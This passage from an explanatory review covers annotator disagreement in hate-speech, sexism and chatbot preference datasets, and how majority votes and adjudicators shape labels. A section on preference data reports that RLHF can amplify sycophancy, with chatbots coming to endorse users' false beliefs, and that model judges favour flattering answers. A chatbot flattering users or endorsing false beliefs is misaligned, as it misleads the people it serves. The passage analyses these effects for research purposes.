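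The associations were much weaker for posts in African American English. Racist beliefs had a correlation of only 0.09 with rating these posts racist, accounting for less than 1% of the variation. None of the beliefs or identities significantly predicted how offensive people found the posts. Black and white annotators' ratings differed by 0.14 standard deviations, which was not significant. But the study had only about 80 Black participants, so it can't rule out a modest difference of up to 0.37 standard deviations.

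The lack of swearing may explain some of this, since an outsider to the dialect is likely to misread a phrase like "his ass". In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, some containing swear words or slurs. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. Conservatives rated the posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. The association with ratings of racism was more than twice as strong for posts containing a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed.

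Given these findings, hiring more Black annotators may not be enough to remove bias. The 2019 experiment suggests that annotators can misjudge the dialect without disagreeing about it. A team that compared Black and white annotators on the five posts without swearing would have found no clear difference, and might have concluded that its labels were unbiased. Race is also an imperfect guide to who knows the dialect, because many African Americans don't use it, or use it only in some situations.

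### Whose views a majority vote represents

If annotators' views differ, a majority vote will match some people's views better than others'. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured this for eight labelling tasks in three datasets by calculating the kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority vote. Kappa was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 annotators who labelled disgust, and for more than 450 of the 1,481 who labelled positive or negative sentiment. If anything, these figures understate the disagreement, because each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority.

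The sentiment dataset also included annotators' backgrounds. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority vote, and Black annotators had an average of 0.37. This difference was statistically significant, but differences by gender and political affiliation were not.

The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviation was about 0.26. If scores for agreement with the majority follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen white annotator would score higher than a randomly chosen Black annotator about 55% of the time. The published test appears to use about 2,390 observations, more than the number of annotators in the dataset, so the gap's statistical significance is hard to judge.

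The gap has at least two possible explanations. Black annotators may have held different views and been outvoted because there were fewer of them, or their labels may have been less consistent for some other reason. Either would lower their agreement with the majority.

### Disputed posts in HateXplain

Many datasets include individual labels but no information about the annotators. One is HateXplain, in which three crowd workers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines the disagreements in this dataset. "Minority" here means the outvoted annotators, who may or may not belong to a social minority.

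The workers disagreed on nearly half of the posts. In the test set, 405 of the 950 disputed posts (42.6%) were split between "hate speech" and "offensive", with nobody choosing "normal". Muhumuza and colleagues interpret this as disagreement about where hate speech begins. They also found that workers disagreed most often on posts whose final label was "offensive" (68%, compared with 51% for "hate speech" and 36% for "normal"). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because "offensive" lies between the other two labels. Workers can miss it in either direction, so it would probably attract the most disagreement even if they erred at random.

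Careless reading is another possible explanation, which can be checked in HateXplain because workers highlighted the words that supported their labels. For each pair of workers, the researchers divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number that at least one had highlighted. On the posts split between hate speech and offensive, this overlap averaged 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some pairs chose different labels even though they had highlighted exactly the same words.

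When workers highlight the same words but choose different labels, careless reading is a less likely explanation, since someone who wasn't paying attention would probably highlight different words. This evidence is weaker for a post with one obvious slur, because even a worker who only skims the post may highlight the slur. The pattern also doesn't show that the workers have different values, since unclear guidelines about where hate speech begins would produce it too.

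Muhumuza and colleagues then trained one model on majority labels, one on soft labels and one to predict each worker's labels separately. All three matched the final label on at least 80% of unanimous posts but only 55–58% of disputed ones. They also report that about 70% of predictions on disputed posts matched the majority, but that figure seems to include predictions that matched none of the workers, because only 29–31% matched an outvoted worker.

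The models' predictions therefore matched the majority label roughly twice as often as the dissenter's, which is about what you would get by picking a worker at random from a two-to-one split. The models differed more clearly in how confident they were when they were wrong about posts split between hate speech and offensive. Average confidence on these errors was 71% for the model trained on majority labels, 65% for the soft-label model and 50% for the model trained on each worker's labels.

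### Sexism in three Arabic dialects

In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) built a dataset that keeps each annotator's label for 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect, two men and one woman, decided whether each comment in that dialect was sexist. They disagreed on 34.1% of the comments.

| | Saudi | Egyptian | Moroccan |
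|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 2,257 | 2,149 | 2,325 |
| Sexist by majority vote | 42.7% | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| Annotators disagreed | 37.8% | 29.5% | 34.8% |
| Sexist according to each annotator (range) | 36.7–49.2% | 32.4–36.2% | 33.2–55.3% |

The last row shows a difference that majority labels would hide. One Moroccan annotator called a third of the comments sexist, and another called more than half of them sexist. Carelessness is unlikely to explain this, because all nine annotators got at least 95% of the clear-cut test comments right and, on average, gave the same answer to 93% of repeated ones. They probably had different thresholds for calling a comment sexist. Two annotators labelled 53–54% of the Moroccan test comments sexist, and the third labelled 35%. If the team had recruited two people like the third, the majority vote would probably have called far fewer comments sexist.

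The differences between dialects are harder to interpret. Moroccan comments may contain more sexism than Egyptian ones, or these three Moroccans may apply a broader definition than these three Egyptians. Annotators labelled only comments in their own dialect, so we can't tell from the dataset which explanation is right. Bazaid and Zubiaga plan to have annotators from the other two dialects label some of the same comments. Gender differences are hard to interpret too, because each dialect had only one female annotator, whose labels could reflect her gender or her own opinion.

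Models made most of their apparent mistakes on comments that annotators disagreed about. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller Arabic models trained on majority labels were wrong on 30–45% of the disputed comments and 9–23% of the unanimous ones. A randomly chosen annotator would also differ from the majority on a third of the disputed comments, so many of these errors may be ordinary differences of opinion.

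One of the researchers' categories, for example, contains 19 comments that generalise about women in a demeaning way. For each comment, at least one model chose the label "sexist", but most of the annotators didn't. For 14 of the 19, one of the three annotators had also called the comment sexist. Scoring against the majority label counts the model's agreement with that person as an error.

### Different perspectives or a badly defined task

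Researchers disagree about what to do with results like these. Perspectivists treat differences between annotators as information that a dataset should preserve. Others, including Oortwijn and colleagues in the procedure described earlier, see disagreement mainly as a sign that the team has defined the task badly.

*The Consensus Trap* takes a strong perspectivist position, arguing that a majority vote typically favours a Western, white, male perspective and that high agreement scores reward teams for removing dissent. In one study it cites, changing the make-up of simulated juries altered 14% of decisions about toxicity. That is enough to matter to many users, although most decisions stayed the same.

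The review draws on 346 papers, but it groups them by theme and doesn't estimate how often voting harms a minority. Its search terms included "epistemic justice" and "perspectivis*" alongside neutral ones such as "gold standard", so papers sympathetic to this view could match more of the terms. The review is therefore better evidence of how the problem can arise than of how common it is.

*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) defends a more limited position that accommodates the critics. It accepts that an item may lack a single correct label either because reasonable people differ or because the task is underspecified. It cites an experiment in which people judged whether an outfit matched a description or broke a dress code with the same wording. People were less likely to say that the outfit broke the code than that it matched the description, perhaps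 because they were thinking about the consequences for the wearer. If a team doesn't say how it will use the labels, some annotators may think they are describing an item and others that they are enforcing a rule, and they will disagree even if they share the same values.

The two explanations can also overlap. Liu and Roth describe research in which how much demographic groups differed depended on the annotation guidelines. Annotators can rely more on their own experience when a rule is vague, so clarifying the rule may shrink a gap between groups. Muhumuza and colleagues suggest changing the task by replacing the choice between "hate speech" and "offensive" with a graded scale of harm.

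Individual labels let a team test whether disagreement comes from unclear guidelines or from groups holding different views. If unclear guidelines are the cause, a clearer version should reduce disagreement, as it did for the "Berlin" example. If groups hold different views, the same people should keep taking the same sides after everyone understands the rule. But a reduction in disagreement doesn't prove that the guidelines were the cause, because the new rule may require everyone to apply one group's view.

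### How much demographic traits explain

Demographic differences in labels are easy to find. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) presents POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people whose sex, age and race matched the US population. In one of its four tasks, 262 people rated 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness on a five-point scale. Black annotators rated the same comments 0.29 points higher than white annotators did, after adjusting for gender, age and education. People aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher than those aged 18 to 25. Men's and women's ratings didn't differ significantly.

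These estimates are less certain than they look. The statistical model accounts for differences between comments but not between individual annotators, so it treats 50 ratings from one unusually strict person as 50 independent pieces of evidence. A few strict people could make a small group look different from the others. That might explain why people aged 60 to 64 stood out while those aged 55 to 59 gave almost the same ratings as the youngest group.

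Pei and Jurgens also compared the ratings with the comments' original offensiveness scores. White annotators' average ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with those scores, compared with about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators. They suggest that the original annotators were mostly white. But a comment had fewer than nine ratings on average, so a typical comment might have six from white annotators and one from a Black annotator, and an average of six ratings is more reliable than a single rating. If *ρ* is the reliability of one rating, the reliability of an average of *k* ratings is

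*kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Agreement among all the annotators (an alpha of 0.29) gives a rough value for *ρ*. The reliability of six ratings is then 0.71, and the expected correlation for a single rating is 0.66 × √(0.29 / 0.71) ≈ 0.42. The gap could therefore arise even if Black and white annotators had the same opinions.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographic traits help predict an individual's labels. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. They trained a model on toxicity labels from 5,002 people, with a separate component for each person. They then added components shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned people to groups at random.

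Real groups did no better than random ones. For men's labels, the model scored 68.0 out of 100 without groups, 67.7 with real gender groups and 67.6 with random groups. For women's labels, the scores were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4, in the same order. None of the differences was statistically significant for any of the four traits. The study didn't test race or politics, the traits most relevant to the findings about African American English.

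The two studies can both be right. Suppose a seventh of annotators rate comments 0.29 points higher than everyone else on average, and the standard deviation of all ratings is one point. This difference accounts for only about 1% of the variation in ratings, so knowing someone's group would do little to predict their next rating. But because the difference is consistently in one direction, changing the mix of annotators can still shift the labels of a whole dataset. Orlikowski and colleagues also had about 22 labels per person and trained their model on some of them, which may already have given it most of the information that a person's demographic group could add.

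The 2021 study by Sap and colleagues suggests another reason why demographic traits predict so little. Beliefs predicted ratings of anti-Black posts better than race did, and people of the same race hold different beliefs. Xu and Jurgens cite similar evidence that moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture does. They add that demographic traits don't consistently explain disagreement on tasks with less social content, such as judging whether words are similar.

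### Separating group differences from error

If two groups rarely agree with each other, their members may hold different views, or one group may simply make more mistakes. Comparing agreement within each group with agreement between them can help to tell these apart. Suppose annotators answer yes or no and make their mistakes independently:

| Situation | Agreement within group A | Agreement within group B | Agreement between groups |
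|---|---|---|---|
| Same views, but A is right 90% of the time and B 70% | 82% | 58% | 66% |
| Opposite views on a fifth of posts, with 90% of labels matching the annotator's own group's view | 82% | 82% | 69% |

Two groups of annotators can disagree to a similar extent because of error or because their views differ. Disagreement within one of the groups suggests error, while consistency within each group suggests a real difference. The analysis by Prabhakaran and colleagues compares each annotator only with the majority. Measuring how often Black annotators agreed with one another would help to show whether they shared a view that the majority vote discarded.

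NUTMEG, the model described earlier, uses similar reasoning, so an annotator who disagrees with the majority but agrees with their own group can still count as reliable. This approach can't show whether the outvoted workers in HateXplain had anything in common, because the dataset has only three labels per post and no demographic information.

Comparing the wrong groups can also hide a pattern. If conservatives and liberals disagree but the team compares only men and women, the disagreement will look like individual variation. Trying many groupings makes the team more likely to find a real pattern, but it also increases the risk of false positives.

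### Which group is biased

Consistent differences between groups of annotators don't show which group is biased. If dialect speakers flag 5% of a set of posts and other annotators flag 30%, the 25-point gap could mean that the speakers are too lenient or that the others are too strict. Fleisig and colleagues point out that people often confuse two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose labels are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but if that annotator is the only one who understands the community, the average may reflect prejudice.

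A team needs evidence from outside the labels to decide which group is right. For "I saw his ass yesterday", it can ask people who speak the dialect what the sentence means. It can also give both groups the same information and see whose labels change, as in the 2019 experiment. Sometimes the posts themselves are enough. None of the five African American English posts without swearing disparages a race, so it is hard for any annotator to justify rating them as racist.

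Even on a task with correct answers, a group can look less accurate partly because the reference answers contain errors. POPQUORN also includes 1,000 reading comprehension questions, on which people with graduate degrees scored higher than those who had only finished high school. Pei and Jurgens checked 50 questions on which people's answers didn't fully match the reference answer. In eight, the reference answer was wrong and at least one person had answered correctly.

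When a disagreement is about values, there may be no independent fact to check the labels against. GPT-5.6 Terra labelled 89 comments as sexist that the majority of annotators and both smaller Arabic models labelled as not sexist. Of these, 35 gave women religious or modesty advice, and all three annotators labelled 23 of the 35 as not sexist. Bazaid and Zubiaga say they can't tell from their data whether the model is biased against religious content or interprets gender norms differently from the annotators. A critic of modesty rules might say the annotators share a bias. To choose a label, the team has to decide whose judgement the dataset should represent.

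### Why the release of individual labels matters

Outsiders can do these analyses only if the team publishes enough information. Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four levels of release:

| What the team releases | What other people can additionally check |
|---|---|
| Final labels | Whether labels vary with the text, such as its dialect |
| Share of annotators who chose each label | Which items caused disagreement |
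| Each annotator's labels, with an anonymous ID | Whether someone is unusually strict or repeatedly outvoted |
| Annotators' backgrounds as well | Whether groups of annotators differ |

Final labels alone can reveal some biases, such as the correlations between dialect and offensiveness found in 2019. But if two annotators flag the same 300 of 1,000 harmless dialect posts, and a third, who speaks the dialect, flags none, someone with only the final labels wouldn't know that one annotator had disagreed on all 300.

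Models can't reliably recover this information from the text. Bazaid and Zubiaga tested whether models could predict which comments annotators had disagreed on. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.67, compared with about 0.6 for a simple model based on word frequencies.

Teams have often discarded individual labels. Of the five earlier Arabic sexism and misogyny datasets that Bazaid and Zubiaga list, only one includes them, and it contains just 964 tweets. Three people labeled each comment for another dataset, but it includes only the comments on which all three agreed, so researchers cannot use it to find out what the annotators disagreed about.

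Publishing annotators' backgrounds risks their privacy, especially for people in small groups. The sentiment dataset that Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed had only one non-binary annotator and two Middle Eastern ones, whom others might identify from a few more details. The researchers left out all groups with fewer than 50 members because there was too little data, so the group comparison also lacks these annotators' views. Pei and Jurgens asked for personal details only after people had finished the task and let them decline, and in the offensiveness task more than 95% answered. Bazaid and Zubiaga give researchers access to their dataset on request. A team that can't share such details can still compare the groups itself and publish the results, but outsiders couldn't check them.

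## Disagreement in preference data for language models

To train a chatbot, developers often show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Each item is a pair of answers, and the label is the annotator's choice. Developers use these choices to train a reward model to score preferred answers higher than rejected ones. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Bias in the annotators' choices can therefore affect answers that no annotator saw.

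### How people compare answers

For NVIDIA's dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had more than 6,400 people compare pairs of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Annotators could not choose a tie, but they could say that neither answer was valid. They had to justify each choice in a sentence or two, and could search the web but not use a language model.

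People don't always repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. This is the expected rate if each person picks their usual favourite 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Two people with identical tastes would then also disagree on about a third of pairs.

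In *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data automatically, human annotators agreed with one another on nearly 80% of 300 samples, and language models on more than 90%. The models may have agreed more because they were more careful, but they may also share a bias.

### How developers settle conflicts

Until recently, outsiders could rarely see these conflicts. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that public preference datasets either had one annotator per pair or contained only combined labels.

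HelpSteer3-Preference has three to five annotators per pair, and Wang and colleagues combine their choices by rule:

1. Remove the pair if anyone said that neither answer was valid.
2. Keep the three choices that are closest together.
3. Remove the pair if those three differ by more than 2 points.
4. Average the three and round to the nearest whole number.

A result of 0 counts as a tie. Ties stay in the dataset, but the team doesn't train reward models on them. The procedure can treat similar disagreements very differently:

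| Annotators' choices | Result |
|---|---|
| −2, 2, 2 | Removed, because the choices are 4 points apart |
| −1, 1, 1 | Average of 0.33, which rounds to a tie |
| −2, −2, 2, 2, 2 | Both −2s discarded, final label of 2 |

In the last case, two of five people clearly preferred the first answer, but the three remaining choices all favour the second. Every pair used for training ends up with three choices on the same side. Three choices within 2 points of each other can favour different answers only if each is −1 or 1, and any such mixture rounds to a tie.

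Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 after this filtering, which they acknowledge is one reason it is so high. Zhang and colleagues calculated a weighted kappa of only 0.39 for the older HelpSteer2 dataset with its disputed pairs included. The two datasets differ in their tasks and annotators, so filtering may not explain the whole gap.

Other teams drop difficult pairs. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed the 15% of samples on which the PhD students labelling them couldn't reach a consensus. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests models only on pairs where someone found one answer "much better", because participants were less consistent about "slightly better" ones.

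Teams have a practical reason to remove conflicting preferences. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on opposing preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues, such as text format. But dropping every pair on which people want different things also removes the evidence that their preferences differ.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) keeps the share of annotators who chose each answer. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes only logical contradictions, such as a chosen answer with a lower quality rating than the rejected one. These made up less than 0.1% of its samples. It keeps other differences between annotators and trains the model to predict a range of possible ratings.

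### What majority voting does to a reward model

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores *r*ᴬ and *r*ᴮ, the probability that someone prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If 60% of people prefer A, the scores should differ by ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41.

Suppose the team replaces this 60–40 split with a single majority label for A. The training loss for the pair is then ln(1 + e^−*d*), where *d* is A's score minus B's. The loss is 0.51 when *d* is 0.41 and 0.05 when *d* is 3, and it keeps falling as *d* grows but never reaches zero. Regularisation, meaning any technique that discourages extreme values, and the influence of other pairs keep *d* from growing indefinitely.

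Other pairs may not help much if the team has voted on them too. Suppose a dataset has many similar pairs of one detailed and one brief answer, and each annotator has a 60% chance of preferring the detailed one:

| Annotators per pair | Pairs the detailed answer wins by majority vote | Implied difference in scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.77 |
| 25 | 85% | 1.70 |

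Collecting one label per pair preserves the 60–40 split across many pairs, though it can't show that any particular pair is disputed. Adding annotators and taking a majority vote exaggerates the split. This brings the labels closer to the right answer if the 40% are making mistakes, but it is misleading if they simply prefer brief answers.

Training the chatbot can enlarge the preference again. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse a standard objective that rewards high scores but penalises the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. At the optimum, the odds of producing A instead of B are the original odds multiplied by

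e^(*β*(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ))

where *β* measures how strongly training pushes towards high scores. If the two answers start out equally likely and *β* is 1, a score difference of 0.41 makes the chatbot choose A 60% of the time, matching the annotators. If *β* is 5, it chooses A 88% of the time. With the difference of 0.77 that results from five-way voting, it chooses A 98% of the time.

### Why people prefer different answers

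Whether this exaggeration does harm depends on why people disagree. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They called a pair of answers divided if annotators preferred different ones, unless every annotator had only a slight preference or saw a tie. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divided, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.

They then read samples of the divided pairs and assigned one or more causes to each:

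| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to more than one interpretation | 20% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
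| What the chatbot says it is able to do | 4% | 4% |

For example, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer had 356 words and the other had 53. Another user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", referring to a type of database. One answer described the server and the other imitated its command line.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect personal preferences rather than mistakes. Their evidence is suggestive, but they inferred the causes from the text and studied only pairs of answers on which annotators disagreed. Annotators probably also agree on many pairs in which one answer is longer, so a difference in length may not explain the disagreement. Three of the researchers agreed moderately when they categorised the same 50 pairs from each dataset (kappa just under 0.6). Some annotators might also have chosen differently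 on another day, as the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often did.

The way annotators are asked to judge answers can create or hide disagreement. HelpSteer2 annotators rated each answer separately from 1 to 5, while MultiPref annotators compared two answers directly. Xu and Jurgens cite Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), who show that separate ratings and direct comparisons capture related but distinct judgements. An annotator who would rate both answers 4 creates a tie in HelpSteer2, but would have to prefer one answer on the HelpSteer3-Preference scale.

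The choice of annotators matters too. One company supplied annotators for the general, science and coding parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, and another for the multilingual part. The first company's labels cluster around "better", and the second's around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained people to give stronger judgements, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier.

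### How models treat divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset, using either combined labels or every individual label, and tested them on new pairs. These are the average probabilities that the Bradley–Terry models gave to whichever answer they preferred:

| Pairs | MultiPref, combined labels | MultiPref, every label | HelpSteer2, combined labels | HelpSteer2, every label |
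|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Divided | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Divided, with strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

Training on every label made the models less confident about all kinds of pairs, so they were still about as confident on pairs that annotators disagreed about as on pairs with agreement. Using a small difference in scores to identify the pairs with disagreement gave an AUC between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

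Reward models that predict a distribution recognised disagreement better than ordinary models did. One version predicts the average and variance of each answer's score, and reached an AUC of 0.62 on MultiPref. Another predicts how many annotators would give each rating from 1 to 5, and reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. The first predicted individual choices as accurately as the ordinary models, so a model can recognise disagreement without losing accuracy. But an AUC of 0.65 is too low for a model to replace labels from several people.

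Many developers also use language models as judges to compare chatbots. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner for 73.8% of the pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. The HelpSteer2 results were less troubling, because the judge picked a winner somewhat less often when annotators disagreed (57.3%) than when they agreed (64.6%).

A model judge that consistently takes one side of a disagreement can penalise chatbots for reasonable behaviour. Zhang and colleagues used one of their distributional models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test that relies on such a judge. In 21 of them, one answer complied with a request and another refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time. In six others, a chatbot asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge preferred the other answer five times. Chatbots that refuse or ask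 questions in such cases would score lower even if many users preferred that behaviour. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from these tests.

### Whether disagreements reveal a slant

Length was the most common cause of disagreement, so anyone reviewing the disputes would notice it, but that wouldn't show them which way the labels lean. If every annotator has a 60% chance of preferring the longer answer, two annotators will disagree on 48% of pairs, compared with only 18% if the chance is 90%. As with other shared biases, a stronger lean leaves fewer disputes to review. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can create such a lean.

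A team can instead look for bias in the final labels. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find common differences between paired answers and had a language model describe them. They then estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. This method needs only one annotator per pair.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that in data from LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19. It also found that the traits people favour vary by dataset. Annotators favoured polite answers in two other datasets, but LMArena users apparently did not.

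Evidence on whether people prefer a confident tone is mixed. Answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 points in HH-RLHF, an early preference dataset, and definitive answers gained 8 points on Reddit. But in PRISM, a dataset focused on values and controversial topics, answers that asserted definitive opinions lost 8 points. A confident tone may also hide mistakes. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites research by Hosking and colleagues in which an assertive tone skewed how many factual errors people noticed.

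Movva and colleagues' estimates are all correlations. Answers with headings may win because people like headings, or because the chatbots that use them also write better answers.

### A controlled comparison

To separate these explanations, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues changed one feature of an answer at a time in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). They used a language model to make answers longer, more like a list, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. The model then rewrote each altered answer without the added feature, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority choice became the human label.

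Reward models and model judges chose the list-like version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, they contradicted the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. On average, adding a feature correlated weakly and negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with a reward model's (0.36).

The results differed greatly by feature, however. People liked lists about as much as the reward models did. They chose the flattering version only about half the time, while the model judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

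These results suggest that some well-known biases become much stronger in the models than in people. The biases were milder in the reward models' training data, where annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. The corresponding figure for jargon was 54.4%.

The experiment doesn't show whether annotators favour length or flattery in ordinary use. Bharadwaj and colleagues lengthened answers with redundant phrases, and people who dislike padding may still prefer a longer answer that tells them more. Their example of flattery, which praises the user's "insightful question" about exercise, is blatant, and subtler agreement may work better. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* reports that Sharma and colleagues found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

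A rate of 50% could also mean that nobody cares about flattery, or that half of people like it and half dislike it. Majority labels can't distinguish these cases, but individual labels could if each person had judged several flattering answers, because people with strong tastes would choose flattery almost always or almost never.

Even a modest preference for agreement can make a chatbot agree more often after training. Suppose a chatbot endorses a user's false belief in 30% of its answers before training, and agreeing answers score 0.41 higher than correcting ones. In the model that Shapira and colleagues analyse, with *β* at 5, training raises that share to about 76%. From a starting share of 1%, it rises to about 7%. Strong training can increase agreement even when correcting answers score higher on average, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can outweigh the rest.

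### Correcting a slant without adjudicating disputes

Once a team has identified a slant, it can change the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues added examples in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature, then retrained the reward models. The models' rate of conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general test barely changed. But conflicts over flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, and those over lists from 12.6% to 17.3%. The original reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did, so the extra examples overcorrected them.

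Movva and colleagues changed the labels on LMArena examples in which users had favoured harmful answers over refusals. This raised the reward model's safety score by 37% without lowering its overall performance.

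## How adjudicators influence the final label

When two annotators disagree about a post, an adjudicator's judgement replaces both of theirs. An adjudicator who knows more than the annotators can correct their mistakes. But the decision may also reflect the adjudicator's own views, the labels already on the screen, or the adjudicator's authority over the annotators.

### The adjudicator's own views

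In the earlier example, two annotators who each wrongly flag 30% of harmless dialect posts disagree on 42 out of 100 and are both wrong about nine. The number of wrong labels after adjudication depends on who settles the 42:

| Adjudicator | Wrong final labels |
|---|---|
| Knows the dialect and is always right | 9 |
| Wrongly flags 30% of posts, like the annotators | 22 |
| Flags every disputed post to be safe | 51 |

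The second adjudicator has the same error rate as a majority vote of three annotators. Giving the final decision to a senior person improves the labels only if that person reads the posts better than the other annotators do.

The third adjudicator flags every disputed post, which treats all disputes alike but makes the dataset more biased. If each annotator wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts in standard English, they disagree on about 10% of them, and flagging every dispute leaves about 10% with wrong labels. Adjudication widens the gap in wrong labels between the two kinds of posts from 25 percentage points to 41, because a strict rule adds the most errors where annotators disagree most.

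Some researchers ask people to consider how their background affects their judgements. In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), this made several annotators more aware of the limits of their perspective, and some revised their answers. Others put in less effort because the task was emotionally demanding. The participants were annotators, not adjudicators, and their revised answers weren't necessarily better.

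### Labels already on the screen

Anchoring is the tendency to move a judgement towards a value one has already seen. It could affect anyone who reviews existing labels, but it is hard to detect from the review alone.

*From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) presents a dataset of questions paired with web documents that may contradict one another. A panel of language models labelled the type of conflict, such as outdated information or differing opinions. Two people who could see the panel's label then reviewed each of 943 records. The first reviewer kept the label in 84.9% of records and the second in 94.9%. At least one reviewer changed the label in 171 records.

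These figures imply that the first reviewer changed 142 labels and that the second kept the panel's label for 123 of them. The second reviewer may have deferred to the panel, or the first may have changed correct labels. A 95% approval rate fits both explanations. If 95% of the labels are correct, a perfect reviewer will keep 95%. If only 80% are correct, a reviewer who notices a quarter of the errors will also keep 95%.

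The two reviewers agreed on 83% of records (kappa 0.77), but this doesn't show that they checked the records carefully, since two people who approved everything would always agree. For a separate set of records, the second reviewer saw the first reviewer's complete answers, and agreement on the same five categories was 95%. Mishra and colleagues call this higher figure a measure of "verification consistency". In three batches totalling 343 records, the second reviewers accepted every answer.

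The review of the 943 records revealed a possible slant. The panel had labelled 158 as conflicting opinions, compared with 120 in the reviewers' first-pass labels, and 20 as misinformation, compared with 31. Mishra and colleagues published the reviewers' labels but left the panel's labels in the dataset, so users can see the difference but have to correct it themselves.

### Experiments with visible and hidden labels

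A team can measure anchoring by comparing people who see a label with people who don't. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked crowd workers to tag 200 excerpts from conversations about covid and vaccination in New York. Five workers tagged each excerpt with themes from a fixed list. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's tags when workers couldn't see them and 81–87% when they could.

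The excerpts were the same, so the accuracy of GPT-4's tags can't explain the increase. Workers took up the suggestions at a similar rate when the interface said they came from an AI system. The change was large enough to alter a study's conclusions. Without suggestions, the workers' majority labels included four cases of people basing vaccine decisions on data, compared with 19 when workers saw suggestions.

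Because the themes are open to interpretation, the experiment can't show which set of labels was better. An earlier experiment, in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), comes closer to doing so. Five trained students analysed the grammar of 360 sentences. For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis from scratch and a second reviewed it. Two others each reviewed the output of a different parser, a program that analyses grammar. None of the reviewers knew whether a person or a program had produced the analysis.

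This gave three sets of reference labels. The table shows how often each parser linked a word to the correct other word in the sentence, according to each set:

| Starting point for the reference labels | Turbo parser | RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| A student's analysis | 87.3% | 87.2% |
| Turbo's output | 91.9% | 89.2% |
| RBG's output | 88.7% | 91.2% |

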